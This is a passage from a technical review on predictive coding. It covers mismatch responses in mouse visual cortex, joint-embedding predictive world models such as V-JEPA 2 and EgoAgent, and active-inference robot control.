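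Silencing the region with a drug reduced V1's responses to the start of running and to frozen walls. The mice also ran more slowly, so the comparison used trials with matching speeds. The responses did not disappear. The drug probably reached only part of the region, and V1 may also receive predictions from other areas.

A signal that accompanies running could still reflect general alertness. Turns provide better evidence because alertness has no direction. When a running mouse turns left, the scene sweeps to the right, which speeds up the backward flow on the mouse's right side and slows it on the left. Left V1 receives input from the right side, and right V1 from the left. About 22% of the fibres tracked the mouse's movements as it steered down a tunnel. Of these, 60% in left V1 preferred left turns and 64% in right V1 preferred right turns, so the majority in each hemisphere preferred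 the turn that speeds up the flow on the side it receives input from.

The researchers mirrored the virtual world for another group of mice, so that a left turn swept the scene to the left. On the first day, most of the movement-tracking fibres in right V1 still preferred right turns. After up to ten daily sessions, most preferred left turns, which now produced the faster flow on the left side. The switch was larger in mice that had learned to steer better. With plain grey walls, the fibres in these trained mice still preferred right turns. If the fibres had carried a copy of the motor command, their preference would not have switched, because the command for a left turn was the same in both worlds.

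The researchers also found that activating the fibres with light in V1 on one side of the brain made mice turn to the opposite side. One explanation is that the light creates an illusion of flow on that side, as if the mouse had veered off course, and the mouse turns to correct for it. The fibres might instead belong to cells that drive turning directly, but the researchers think this less likely because it would not explain why such cells send branches to V1.

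### The objection from ordinary tuning

V1 neurons prefer different visual speeds, and running amplifies many of their responses. Muzzu and Saleem argue that these two facts could produce apparent mismatch neurons without any prediction. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1.0 for a still picture and 0.2 for a moving one, and running doubles both. Stopping the picture then raises its activity by 0.8 when the mouse stands still and by 1.6 when it runs. Because the rise is larger during running, the neuron would count as a mismatch neuron under Keller's test.

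To check this, Muzzu and Saleem recorded 1,019 units while mice watched drifting stripes whose speed never depended on running. In a quarter of the trials, the stripes stopped for a second. About 60% of the units responded reliably to the stops, 345 by firing more and 270 by firing less. The responses were larger when the mice were running. By Keller's criterion, 13% of the units were mismatch neurons. Stops produced similar responses in all eight drift directions, although a mouse running forward should expect stripes to drift from front to back. In a smaller test of 109 units, those that fired more at a stop mostly preferred still stripes.

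In *Locomotion-induced gain of visual responses cannot explain visuomotor mismatch responses*, Vasilevskaya, Widmer and colleagues (2023) objected that Muzzu and Saleem had not compared the responses they recorded with the closed-loop responses they were trying to explain. Vasilevskaya and colleagues made this comparison using earlier recordings of 7,094 upper-layer neurons. In mice raised with normal coupling between running and visual flow, a halt in the flow produced the largest response in closed loop, a smaller one when the mouse ran during a replay, and the smallest when it stood still during a replay. In mice raised without this coupling, responses were similar in closed loop and when the mouse ran during a replay.

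Subtraction can explain why responses to a halt differ between closed loop and replay, but amplification by running cannot, since the mouse runs in both. For a mouse running at 20 centimetres a second in closed loop, a halt raises the error from 0 to 20. During a replay, the walls may already be moving at 10, so the error is 10 before the halt and rises by only 10. Vasilevskaya and colleagues also found that the responses during replay shrank as the session went on, as one would expect if the mouse was learning that its running no longer controlled the walls.

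In *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, Muzzu and Saleem (2023) found the closed-loop result convincing evidence of a mismatch signal in the population. But they noted that the mice had grown up in the dark, with only six two-hour sessions of virtual reality, so animals raised normally still needed testing. In mice raised without coupling between running and visual flow, a halt in the flow also produced a larger response during running than at rest. Keller's criterion would therefore have found mismatch neurons in animals that had no basis for predicting visual flow from their running. Muzzu and Saleem proposed counting only the difference between the response to a halt in closed loop and the response while running during a replay. This would probably reduce the share of mismatch neurons below the roughly 10% reported earlier.

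Later recordings suggest that tuning alone does not explain mismatch responses. *Experience shapes chandelier cell function and structure in the visual cortex* separates V1's excitatory neurons into those that respond mainly to pictures and those that respond mainly to running, and finds stronger mismatch responses in the second group. Vasilevskaya and Keller reversed the coupling for some mice, so that running forward made the walls move forward. Halting the walls tended to activate different neurons under normal and reversed coupling, whereas a simple preference for still pictures would predict the same ones. A preference for certain directions of motion could account for part of this difference.

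Similar responses occur outside mouse V1. Solyga and Keller (2025), in *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex*, coupled both sound and visual flow to running. Neurons in auditory cortex responded when the sound stopped matching the running, and responded more when the visual flow stopped matching it at the same moment. Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026), in *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, report a similar response in people, measured with scalp electrodes.

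### Surprise without subtraction

Animals can also predict what they will see from their location. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* (Furutachi, Franklin et al., 2024) tested this kind of prediction and found no subtraction of the expected input from the actual input. Mice were trained for five days in a virtual corridor that always showed the patterns A, B, A, B. The patterns moved at a constant speed whatever the mouse did, so it could predict them only from its place in the corridor. On the sixth day, a new pattern C replaced the last B in 10% of trials. Upper-layer V1 neurons responded more strongly to C when it was unexpected, and the extra response faded once C appeared in every trial.

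The researchers then placed C where the mice expected B on some trials and where they expected A on others. Consider a neuron whose response is 1.0 to C, 0.4 to B and 0 to A. If it subtracted the expected pattern, its response to C would be 0.6 where the mice expected B and 1.0 where they expected A. If surprise amplified its response by 50%, the response would be 1.5 in both places. The real responses in the two places were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91 across neurons. Another unexpected pattern, D, activated largely different neurons, so the responses to C were not a general alarm signal. Surprise mainly amplified the responses of the neurons most selective for the pattern shown.

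Furutachi and colleagues traced the amplification to the pulvinar, a visual region of the thalamus, and VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron in V1. Silencing either reduced responses to unexpected patterns but not to expected ones. Stimulating the pulvinar's fibres alone weakened V1's responses, because the fibres also excite some SOM cells, another inhibitory type, which restrain V1's excitatory neurons. VIP cells inhibit those SOM cells, which reduces this restraint. When the researchers stimulated the pulvinar's fibres and the VIP cells together, V1 amplified its response to a fully expected pattern as if the pattern were unexpected.

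This undermines the general claim that V1 neurons signal the difference between prediction and input. It is weaker evidence about running mice, because Furutachi and colleagues expect errors in predictions based on the animal's own actions to involve separate, movement-related pathways.

### Testing the circuit itself

Even if V1 subtracts a movement-based prediction, its wiring may differ from that in Rao and Ballard's model. In the usual mapping of the model onto cortex, upper-layer neurons signal errors, and neurons in the deeper layer 5 hold the state, called $r$ in section one. Under this mapping, Rao and Ballard's hierarchical model and a later non-hierarchical one predict opposite effects of one group of neurons on the other. Vasilevskaya and Keller tested both predictions by activating one group with light and recording from the other.

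| Neurons activated | Neurons recorded | Hierarchical model | Non-hierarchical model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | Positive-error | More active | Less active | More active |
| Layer 5 | Negative-error | Less active | More active | Less active |
| Positive-error | Layer 5 | Less active | More active | Trend toward more active |
| Negative-error | Layer 5 | More active | Less active | Less active |

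The hierarchical model gets the first two rows right and the non-hierarchical model the last two, so neither describes the whole circuit.

Layer 5 behaves like the actual input $T$ in the subtraction that the error neurons perform. Vasilevskaya and Keller tested this by removing the visual flow and using light to drive layer 5 in proportion to the mouse's running speed. When they broke this link for a second, the upper layers responded much as they do to frozen walls, and largely the same neurons were involved. The upper layers may therefore be predicting activity in layer 5 instead of the signal from the eyes.

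One weakness of the method is that the light activates whole populations at once. If each neuron excites a few partners and inhibits many others, the experiment may have detected mainly the inhibition. In that case, every sign in the table would reverse and layer 5 would supply the prediction, but the two models would still fail. The researchers may also have missed cell types. If each experiment found only half of the circuit, a version of predictive coding with two parallel sets of error neurons could fit the data. Vasilevskaya and Keller doubt this version, partly because psychoactive drugs can change activity patterns in layer 5 without matching changes in the upper layers.

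Learning may also depend on more than Rao and Ballard's local errors. *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex* describes a brainstem nucleus whose fibres respond both to unexpected visual motion and to unexpected halts in visual flow during running. Such a signal can indicate to the cortex that a prediction failed, but not in which direction. When the fibres were stimulated while mice ran through a virtual world, V1 learned much faster to suppress its responses to the visual flow that running normally causes.

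### Predicting in an abstract space

Vasilevskaya and Keller propose that the cortex resembles a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of network that predicts its own internal description of an input and never reconstructs the input itself. Mohammadi, Halvagal and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures*, built a model of this kind called recurrent predictive learning. An encoder turns each video frame into a description $z_t$, an integrator combines the descriptions over time into a memory $c_t$, and a predictor $f$ uses the memory to forecast a later description:

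$$e_{t+\Delta} = z_{t+\Delta} - f(c_t)$$

This objective has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same description, so the error is always zero. The model relies on the asymmetry between its target and its predictor to avoid collapse.

After training on 5.7 hours of synthetic video, in which cartoon animals drifted and spun inside a square, linear formulas could recover each animal's identity, position, velocity and orientation from $c_t$ almost as accurately as from a network trained with labels. When the researchers instead trained the predictor to match its own later output, the network kept identity and position but largely lost velocity and orientation. Predicting the integrator's next state also worked less well, especially with noisy video. Mohammadi and colleagues suspect that an integrator can lower this error by producing a predictable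 signal unrelated to the video. The editors of eLife called the evidence incomplete, including the evidence that the model can estimate how an object moves.

It is also unclear how the model maps onto the cortex. Vasilevskaya and Keller place the encoder in the upper layers and the integrator in the deep layers. But the encoder supplies the target in this model, while their own recordings suggest that the deep layers supply it.

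Earlier recordings showed that a halt excites most upper-layer neurons and inhibits almost all excitatory neurons in layer 5. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* starts from this difference and reports mismatch signals consistent with the recordings in another model of this family, which learns to predict its upcoming input.

In Mohammadi's videos, a stationary observer watches moving animals. Ghaemi, Bakhtiari and Muller (2025), in *Self-supervised predictive learning across saccades enables visual path integration*, added the observer's movement. Their network takes a series of low-resolution glances at a picture, receives each eye movement as an input, and predicts its internal description of the next glance. It learned to track where it was looking using only the eye movements. Over longer series its estimate drifted, and the glances partly corrected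 the drift.

### The animal's own path

These experiments and models test the forward model $p(x' \mid m, h)$, which bases its predictions on a given movement $m$. The fibres in Leinweber's study become active before a run, but a signal that prepares a movement would also come before the run, so this early activity is not evidence that V1 forecasts the animal's path and learns from the error.

Pezzulo and colleagues describe evidence of internal movement sequences in other nervous systems. In a worm held still under a microscope, the activity of 109 neurons cycled through states that matched crawling forward, reversing and turning. Part of that structure may come from the analysis, because the researchers trained their model to identify these behaviours. When an animal navigates, bursts of activity in its hippocampus represent a sequence of places ahead that it has not yet reached. These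 bursts are the closest counterpart to predicting a trajectory. The review links them to planning and memory, but does not describe the brain checking them against the path the animal then takes.

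## What the network predicts: pixels, learned features and body pose

Gornet and Thomson's Minecraft network predicts every pixel of the next frame, while Mohammadi and colleagues' model predicts its own learned features of the next frame. The choice of target determines which errors training corrects.

Suppose the corridor robot passes a window with a tree blowing in the wind outside. In a 64 × 64 colour picture, the window fills a quarter of the frame, or 3,072 of the 12,288 numbers. If the moving leaves make the prediction wrong by 0.1 for each of those numbers, they add about 31 to the squared error, and training cannot remove that part. Getting a 16-pixel door handle wrong by 0.5 in all 48 of its numbers adds only 12, although the robot needs the handle and not the leaves. A network that minimises squared error can predict a green blur, but a generative model has to learn how leaves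 might look, which uses up capacity.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) make this argument for predicting learned features instead of pixels. An encoder turns each picture into a set of numbers, called features, which can omit the leaves but keep the handle. Mohammadi and colleagues' model uses this design, called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

### How feature prediction collapses

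An encoder that is free to leave things out can also leave out everything, and collapse. Let $c$ be any fixed vector:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(x_t) = c \quad \text{for every picture } x_t$$

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) = c \quad \Rightarrow \quad \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 = 0$$

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that training a model to predict its next features leads the encoder to give every observation the same features if nothing else constrains it, even when the model receives the agent's actions. The prediction is then always right, but a robot's features are the same at the charging dock as in the lift.

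Collapse can also be gradual. At the T-junction, the brightness of the wall ahead is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the encoder multiplies brightness by a weight $w$, the best prediction is $w/2$ and the expected squared error is $0.25w^2$. Reducing $w$ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.0025, although the network predicts the turn no better than before. The loss pushes the encoder to drop the wall as well as the leaves because it doesn't distinguish details that matter from those that don't.

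Predicting pixels does not risk collapse, because the camera fixes the target. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) note in *LeVJEPA* that pixel-reconstruction methods need no protection against it.

### Keeping the features informative

A contrastive loss, like the one Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, makes the network pick the true next picture out of several candidates. Let $s_j$ be the similarity between the predicted features and those of candidate $j$, and let candidate 1 be the true one:

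$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

A collapsed encoder gives all candidates the same score, so the loss is $\log N$, or 2.3 with ten candidates. If the true picture scores 5 and the others score 0, the loss falls to 0.06. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018, cited in *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA*, 2026) named this combination of prediction and contrast. "Predictive coding" there means the learning principle, not the circuit theory.

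Later methods dropped the wrong candidates. They keep two copies of the encoder, one that learns from the prediction error and one that supplies the targets. The target copy has weights $\bar\theta$ and slowly follows the learning copy's weights $\theta$:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow m\,\bar{\theta} + (1 - m)\,\theta$$

With $m = 0.996$, half of any change in the learning copy reaches the target copy after about 173 steps. The error signal does not flow into the target copy, so training cannot lower the error by adjusting that copy directly. But a constant output in both copies would still give zero error, so the method discourages this collapse without ruling it out. Kuhn and colleagues note that there is no analytical guarantee against it.

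Variance regularisation penalises features that vary too little across a batch of images. VICReg, a widely used version, also penalises features that duplicate one another. Maes et al. and Kuhn et al. use a stricter test, SIGReg, which pushes the whole distribution of features toward a Gaussian. It projects the batch onto random directions and measures how far each projection deviates from a Gaussian. In Kuhn et al.'s formula, this deviation is 0 for a perfect Gaussian and about 0.41 for an encoder that always outputs zero. LeWorldModel needs only this penalty and the prediction loss, with one weight to tune. It beat PLDM, an earlier model with seven loss terms, by 18% in success rate on a simulated task of pushing a block into place.

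Designers can also freeze the encoder so that the target stays fixed. The drawback is that the features contain only what the encoder's original training kept. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train the target encoder to predict pixels, freeze it, and then train a second network to predict its features.

Features can vary across inputs and still be useless to a moving agent. For example, an encoder that outputs only a code for the building can satisfy a variance penalty because the code differs between buildings. But the code stays constant as the agent walks around inside one, so predicting it is trivial. *MotionJEPA* (2026) addresses a related failure, in which features stop reflecting change over time, and *AVL-JEPA* (2026) addresses the loss of information about dynamics.

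### V-JEPA 2 and its successors

JEPA began with single images in 2023, according to *VJEPA* (2026). *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, which applied the method to video, and V-JEPA 2 scaled it up to more than a million hours of internet video and a billion-parameter encoder. During training, a predictor estimates the features of hidden blocks of each clip from the visible blocks. The target features come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that processes the whole clip.

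Assran and colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder without movement data. They then froze it and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor receives the arm's pose and its change of pose between frames, and outputs the features of the next frame. Its "actions" are therefore measured self-motion rather than commands.

They compared it with Cosmos, a video-generation model that they adapted to the same robot data. A planner used each model to choose the arm's movements in ten trials per task.

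| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% |

The planner took 16 seconds to choose each movement with V-JEPA 2-AC and four minutes with Cosmos, even though it tried ten times as many candidates with V-JEPA 2-AC. The results in the table therefore reflect the speed of feature prediction as well as its quality. Cosmos might have done better with as many candidates, but choosing each movement would have taken much longer.

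*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley et al., 2026) applies the loss to visible patches as well as hidden ones, so that each patch's features describe its own part of the scene. Together with other changes, this raised the success rate for grasping on a real robot by 20 points over V-JEPA 2-AC. LeVJEPA removes the target encoder and the predictor. It matches the features of different crops of one clip and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. Trained on the same data, it equalled or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds world action models on predictive features. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study that probed video models and credited prediction, rather than reconstruction, for features useful in choosing actions.

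Most of these models output a single best guess. At the T-junction, if the encoder keeps the wall's colour, that guess is again an average, this time of two sets of features. *VJEPA* instead predicts a probability distribution over future features.

### Predicting the view and the body together

V-JEPA 2-AC takes movement as an input but does not predict it. *EgoAgent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one transformer to predict both the features of the next image and the camera wearer's next movements. Its main dataset, Ego-Exo4D, has 221 hours of first-person video with 3D body poses. Software estimated 9.2 million of the poses, and people labelled 376,000 by hand. A second dataset adds about 1.5 million frames of city walks without poses.

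Each clip covers 20 frames, split into four steps. A step contains one picture and five body poses, and each pose gives the positions of 17 body points relative to the camera. The transformer receives four kinds of item in a fixed order at each step:

1. The picture.
2. An action query, which is a learned marker that prompts the network to output the poses for this step.
3. The actual poses.
4. A state query, which prompts it to output the features of the next picture.

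Each item can use only itself and earlier items, so the action query can use the current picture and past poses but not the poses it must predict. The state query comes after those poses and can use them. This order follows the first product of the chain rule, with a motion forecast $p(m \mid h)$ and then a forward model $p(x' \mid m, h)$.

The predictor does this. A second branch, the observer, processes only images and turns the real next image into the target features. Its weights slowly follow the predictor's, with $m = 0.996$. Copying weights between the branches could be a problem because only the predictor handles poses. Chen and colleagues explain that the separate queries keep the action-specific parts apart from the parts the two branches share.

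Training minimises the average over the steps of a weighted sum:

$$L = 2\,L_{rep} + L_{pred} + 3\,L_{act}$$

The action loss $L_{act}$ is the absolute difference between predicted and recorded poses. The feature loss $L_{pred}$ compares the predicted features of the next picture with the observer's features, after converting both into probabilities over 65,536 learned categories. The representation loss $L_{rep}$ compares the two branches' features for different crops of the same picture. This loss also works on video without poses.

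Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of the network. To test state prediction, they checked whether the predicted features were closer to those of the real next frame than to those of any other frame in the test video. To test visual representation, they froze the network and used its features to classify photographs and to control a simulated three-fingered robot.

| Test | EgoAgent, 1.13 billion parameters | EgoAgent, 284 million parameters | Comparison model |
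|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the next picture | 46.4% | 43.0% | 30.2% (DoRA) |
| Error in joint position | 12.5 cm | 12.9 cm | 13.3 cm (siMLPe) |
| Error in joint speed | 81.5 cm/s | 82.2 cm/s | 81.9 cm/s (siMLPe) |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 35.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% (DoRA) |
| Moving a cube with the robot | 57.7% | 54.2% | 48.1% (DoRA) |

DoRA, an image encoder trained on first-person video, doesn't predict the future. In the first test it receives no poses and looks for the frame most similar to the current one. The 16-point gain therefore shows that a forecast using body movement beats visual similarity, which is a weak baseline. siMLPe predicts motion from five past poses and no pictures, yet its position error is within a centimetre of EgoAgent's. On photographs, the smaller EgoAgent is only 0.1 points ahead of DoRA. DoRA's score fell to 31.5% when Chen and colleagues trained it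 on EgoAgent's data, perhaps because it learns by tracking objects, which often leave the frame in Ego-Exo4D.

The ablations are better evidence about joint training. Chen and colleagues trained the smaller network for a fifth of the usual time with different combinations of losses.

| Losses used | Finding the next picture | Joint position error | Joint speed error | Classifying ImageNet photographs |
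|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 37.8% | 14.49 cm | 88.6 cm/s | 22.3% |
| Action and representation | – | 14.70 cm | 89.6 cm/s | 21.0% |
| Feature and representation | 34.9% | – | – | 21.3% |
| Feature and action | 25.9% | 14.49 cm | 88.8 cm/s | – |
| Feature only | 33.2% | – | – | – |
| Action only | – | 14.32 cm | 91.1 cm/s | – |
| Representation only | – | – | – | 21.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the tasks reinforce one another. State prediction and classification are most accurate with all three losses. But adding only the action loss to the feature loss cuts state prediction accuracy from 33.2% to 25.9%, and adding either prediction loss to the representation loss slightly lowers classification accuracy. For classification, they suggest that the feature and action losses help only together, because either one may give the network noisy guidance without the other. Combining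 the losses does little to improve motion prediction. The position error is lowest with the action loss alone, although joint speeds are more accurate with the other losses present. Several of these differences are small, and the results include no repeated runs to show how much chance contributes.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the learned features with those of VQGAN, a network trained to reconstruct images. With all three losses, accuracy at finding the next picture fell from 37.8% to 15.6%. With only the feature and action losses, it fell from 25.9% to 20.6%, but the joint position error improved from 14.49 to 13.57 cm, the best in the set. Image detail may therefore help predict body pose even when it makes the next picture harder to recognise. Each version searches for the next picture in its own feature space, so their accuracies are not exactly comparable.

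### Body pose as an input

*Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction* (Bai, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses body pose as an input instead of predicting it. Its model, PEVA, takes past video and a change in the wearer's pose and generates the next frame with diffusion, so it learns only the forward model. Earlier navigation models described movement by speed and heading, which doesn't capture actions like reaching into a refrigerator that change the view without walking. PEVA describes each change in pose with 48 numbers, three for the movement of the whole body and three for the rotation of each of 15 upper-body joints.

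Its target is closer to pixels than EgoAgent's, since a frozen autoencoder compresses each frame and the model's output can be decoded back into an image. Many actions take seconds, so each training sample has 16 frames taken at irregular intervals from a 32-second window, and the model is given the length of each gap.

Bai and colleagues compared PEVA with the navigation architecture it extends by having both predict frames two seconds ahead. PEVA's frames were slightly closer to the real ones on two standard measures of perceptual difference, scoring 0.303 against 0.313 on LPIPS and 0.193 against 0.202 on DreamSim (lower is better). PEVA was also slightly better on clips of single movements, such as raising one hand. Model size had a much larger effect, with LPIPS falling from 0.370 for the smallest version to 0.298 for the largest. The ablations varied the model's size, its memory and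 the encoding of the pose, but not the number of joints it received, so it is unclear how much of PEVA's small gain over the older architecture comes from knowing the whole body's pose.

### Navigation in a dense feature space

PEVA inherits its compressed images from earlier navigation models, and compression can discard the layout of a scene. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RAE-NWM*, tested which kind of image description makes movement easiest to predict. They froze several encoders and fitted a linear formula to each:

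$$\hat{z}_{i+k} = z_i + A z_i + B m$$

Here $z_i$ describes the current picture, $m$ is the movement over the next $k$ steps, and $A$ and $B$ are the fitted matrices. Features from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, were far more predictable than those from the compressing autoencoder. Shuffling the DINOv2 features among positions in the picture removed much of this difference, so the advantage depends on spatial layout.

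RAE-NWM predicts all of these features, 768 numbers for each of 256 patches. That is 196,608 numbers per picture, about 60 times as many as in the compressed pictures of *Unified World Models*, so a feature target can be large. The encoder is frozen, which makes collapse impossible. The network uses a generative method called flow matching instead of making a single best guess. In training, the true features are mixed with noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from one to the other.

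Zhang and colleagues compared their model with NWM, an earlier model that predicts compressed images, and with a version of their own model that outputs a single best guess. The table shows the error in the two-second paths that a planner chose using each model.

| Recordings | NWM | DINOv2 features, best guess | RAE-NWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, among people (SACSoN) | 4.12 | 3.14 | 2.91 |
| Off-road (RECON) | 1.13 | 1.46 | 1.36 |
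| Following social norms (SCAND) | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.14 |

On the indoor recordings, the best-guess version achieves most of the improvement, which suggests that the features matter most. On SCAND, the best-guess version does worse than NWM, and only the generative version does better. The best-guess version's decoded pictures are blurry with ghost images, as expected from averaging. NWM does better off-road. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to grass and other fine texture, which DINOv2 tends to ignore and the compressed pictures partly preserve. This texture can help a robot locate itself in a field, even if it looks like noise indoors.

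The advantage of the features grows with time. On the off-road data, NWM's predicted pictures were slightly better at first, but after 16 seconds their LPIPS error was 0.554, compared with 0.472 for RAE-NWM. In a simulated test of reaching a place shown in a photograph, RAE-NWM succeeded in 79% of episodes and NWM in 43%. RAE-NWM has about a third of NWM's parameters, but the two also differ in architecture, so these gains don't come from the target alone. To isolate the target's effect, Zhang and colleagues put NWM's autoencoder into their own design. The pictures from this version again started out better and then deteriorated faster.

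### Separating the body from its surroundings

Predicting pixels can also teach a network which part of the image is the robot's body. *Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) reserves 32 of the encoder's 2,048 output features for the agent and uses the rest for the scene. A recurrent network updates only the agent features, using the robot's planned actions. A decoder then predicts the future image from the updated agent features and the old scene features.

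When a robot arm swings past a cupboard, the scene features, taken before the swing, can reproduce the cupboard but not the arm's new position. The network can reduce the error only by encoding that position in the 32 numbers that change. Those numbers can hold little else, so the network uses them for what the actions predict best, which is the arm. In this way, it learns a version of the distinction between reafference and exafference without labels showing which pixels belong to the robot.

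The boundary between the robot and its surroundings can move. In a task with a door, the model predicted the arm's movement but not the door's. In a task with a hammer, it also predicted the hammer's movement once the robot had picked it up, because the hammer then followed the robot's actions. The boundary is imperfect when the arm touches other objects. On recordings of a real robot, the model often blurred objects that the arm was about to push.

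Nunes and colleagues added this prediction task to DrQ-v2, a reinforcement-learning method that learns control from images. The robot first spent 25,000 steps making random movements, because early goal-seeking movements were too similar for the network to learn the link between action and image. Adding the task improved results on 17 of 25 simulated tasks, with larger gains on tasks that involve tools. The combined method also did better overall than SEAR, which receives a mask of the robot's outline from the simulator. Enlarging the agent features made learning worse, perhaps because the network then began to predict the surroundings as well.

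The addition did not help on tasks with distracting, changing backgrounds. Nunes and colleagues suggest this is because they had tuned the settings on other tasks and because a pixel loss forces the encoder to use capacity on the background. They propose replacing the pixel loss with a contrastive one.

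## How predicted movement becomes actual movement

EgoAgent predicts where a person's joints will be next, but its output is only a list of positions. A robot that predicts its own next pose still has to convert the prediction into motor torque. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, proposes a simple way to do this. The agent predicts its joint sensor readings, and a low-level controller moves the body until the readings match the prediction.

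### Making a prediction come true

If the corridor robot predicts a closed door and sees an open one, it should revise its estimate of the door. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that when a prediction about the body's position is wrong, the nervous system keeps the prediction and moves the body to match it. On their account, the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of the signals from sensors in the muscles. The spinal cord compares this with the actual signals, and any difference makes the muscle contract until the two agree. The knee-jerk reflex uses the same kind of circuit. A tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, its sensors signal an unexpected length, and the muscle shortens.

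Conventional theories of motor control need both an inverse model and a forward model. In active inference, one model predicts both what the agent will see and what it will sense from its joints, and reflexes turn the joint predictions into movement. This last step is easy because calculating muscle force from a joint angle is much simpler than calculating it from a position in the room.

Adams and colleagues offer anatomical evidence. The fibres running down from the motor cortex resemble those running from higher to lower visual areas, for instance in the cortical layers where they start and how widely they branch. If the visual fibres carry predictions, as the circuit theory of predictive coding holds, the motor fibres may do so too. The recordings from mouse V1 only partly support the idea that the visual fibres carry predictions.

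The theory treats revising an estimate and moving a limb as two ways to lower the same quantity, free energy. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent's model assigned to what it sensed. Taniguchi and colleagues explain that if errors are Gaussian with a fixed variance, minimising free energy means minimising squared prediction errors plus a term that keeps the agent's estimate close to its prior expectation. Each squared error is weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the error's variance.

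For a robot's elbow, let $\mu$ be the estimated angle, which the theory calls a belief. Let $s_p$ be the angle that the joint sensor reports and $s_v$ the angle that the robot reads from its camera picture, with precisions $\pi_p$ and $\pi_v$. Without the prior expectation, the free energy is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_v (s_v - \mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_p (s_p - \mu)^2$$

and the belief and the arm change in small steps proportional to

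$$\Delta\mu \propto \pi_v (s_v - \mu) + \pi_p (s_p - \mu), \qquad \Delta a \propto -\pi_p (s_p - \mu)$$

The rule for the arm is a simple case of the one in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*. The arm's rule contains only the proprioceptive error because that is the error reflexes act on. A visual error can move the arm only by changing the belief. *Active inference and speech motor control* describes the same arrangement for speech, where errors in how a word sounds affect the muscles through proprioceptive predictions.

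Suppose the belief is 30 degrees and both sensors read 20. With equal precisions, two errors pull the belief down and only one drives the arm up, so the belief covers two thirds of the gap. The table assumes equal step sizes for the belief and the arm.

| Visual precision | Proprioceptive precision | Belief falls by | Arm rises by | They meet at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.7° | 3.3° | 23.3° |
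| 4 | 1 | 8.3° | 1.7° | 21.7° |
| 1 | 4 | 5.6° | 4.4° | 24.4° |
| 0 (camera off) | 1 | 5.0° | 5.0° | 25.0° |

The arm never reaches 30 degrees because nothing in this version of $F$ keeps the belief $\mu$ at 30. Adding the prior term $\tfrac{1}{2}\pi_g(\mu - 30)^2$ fixes this by giving the robot a constant expectation that its elbow is at 30 degrees. With all three precisions at 1, the belief first drops to about 25.6, then climbs back as the arm rises, and both end at 30. If $\pi_g$ is 10, the belief drops only to about 28.6.

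If somebody holds the arm at 20 degrees, the belief settles at the precision-weighted average, which is 23.3 degrees when $\pi_g$ is 1 and 28.3 degrees when it is 10. The motor pushes against the person in proportion to the remaining error, so the arm gives way more easily when $\pi_g$ is lower.

### Finding the latent state from recent errors

Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) builds robots whose networks predict the robot's joint angles together with what it will see or where an object will be. The controller drives the motors toward the predicted angles.

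The group's main network is PV-RNN, a variational recurrent neural network inspired by predictive coding. It was first described in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition* (2018). The survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) explains that an earlier network was random only in its starting state. PV-RNN draws a new random latent variable $z_t$ at every step, so it can represent a choice that arises halfway through a movement.

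Before each step, the network's memory gives a probability distribution for $z_t$, called the prior $p$. After the robot has sensed something, the network adjusts this to a second distribution, the posterior $q$. Both the training and the adjustment minimise

$$F = \sum_t \left[\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ contains everything the robot senses, including its joint angles, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight $w$, which the group calls the meta-prior, plays a similar role to $\pi_g$ at the elbow. The higher $w$ is, the closer the latent state stays to the network's learned prediction and the less sensory input changes it.

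Many world models use a separate network that computes the posterior in one pass. PV-RNN instead stores the mean and variance of $q$ for each recent step as adjustable numbers. It replays the recent past, compares its predictions with what the robot sensed, and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent while its weights stay fixed. This process, which Tani's group calls error regression, allows a new observation to change the network's estimate of an earlier moment. For example, if the network predicts that the robot is lifting a cylinder but the robot sees the cylinder still on the table, the network can revise its estimate of the grasp.

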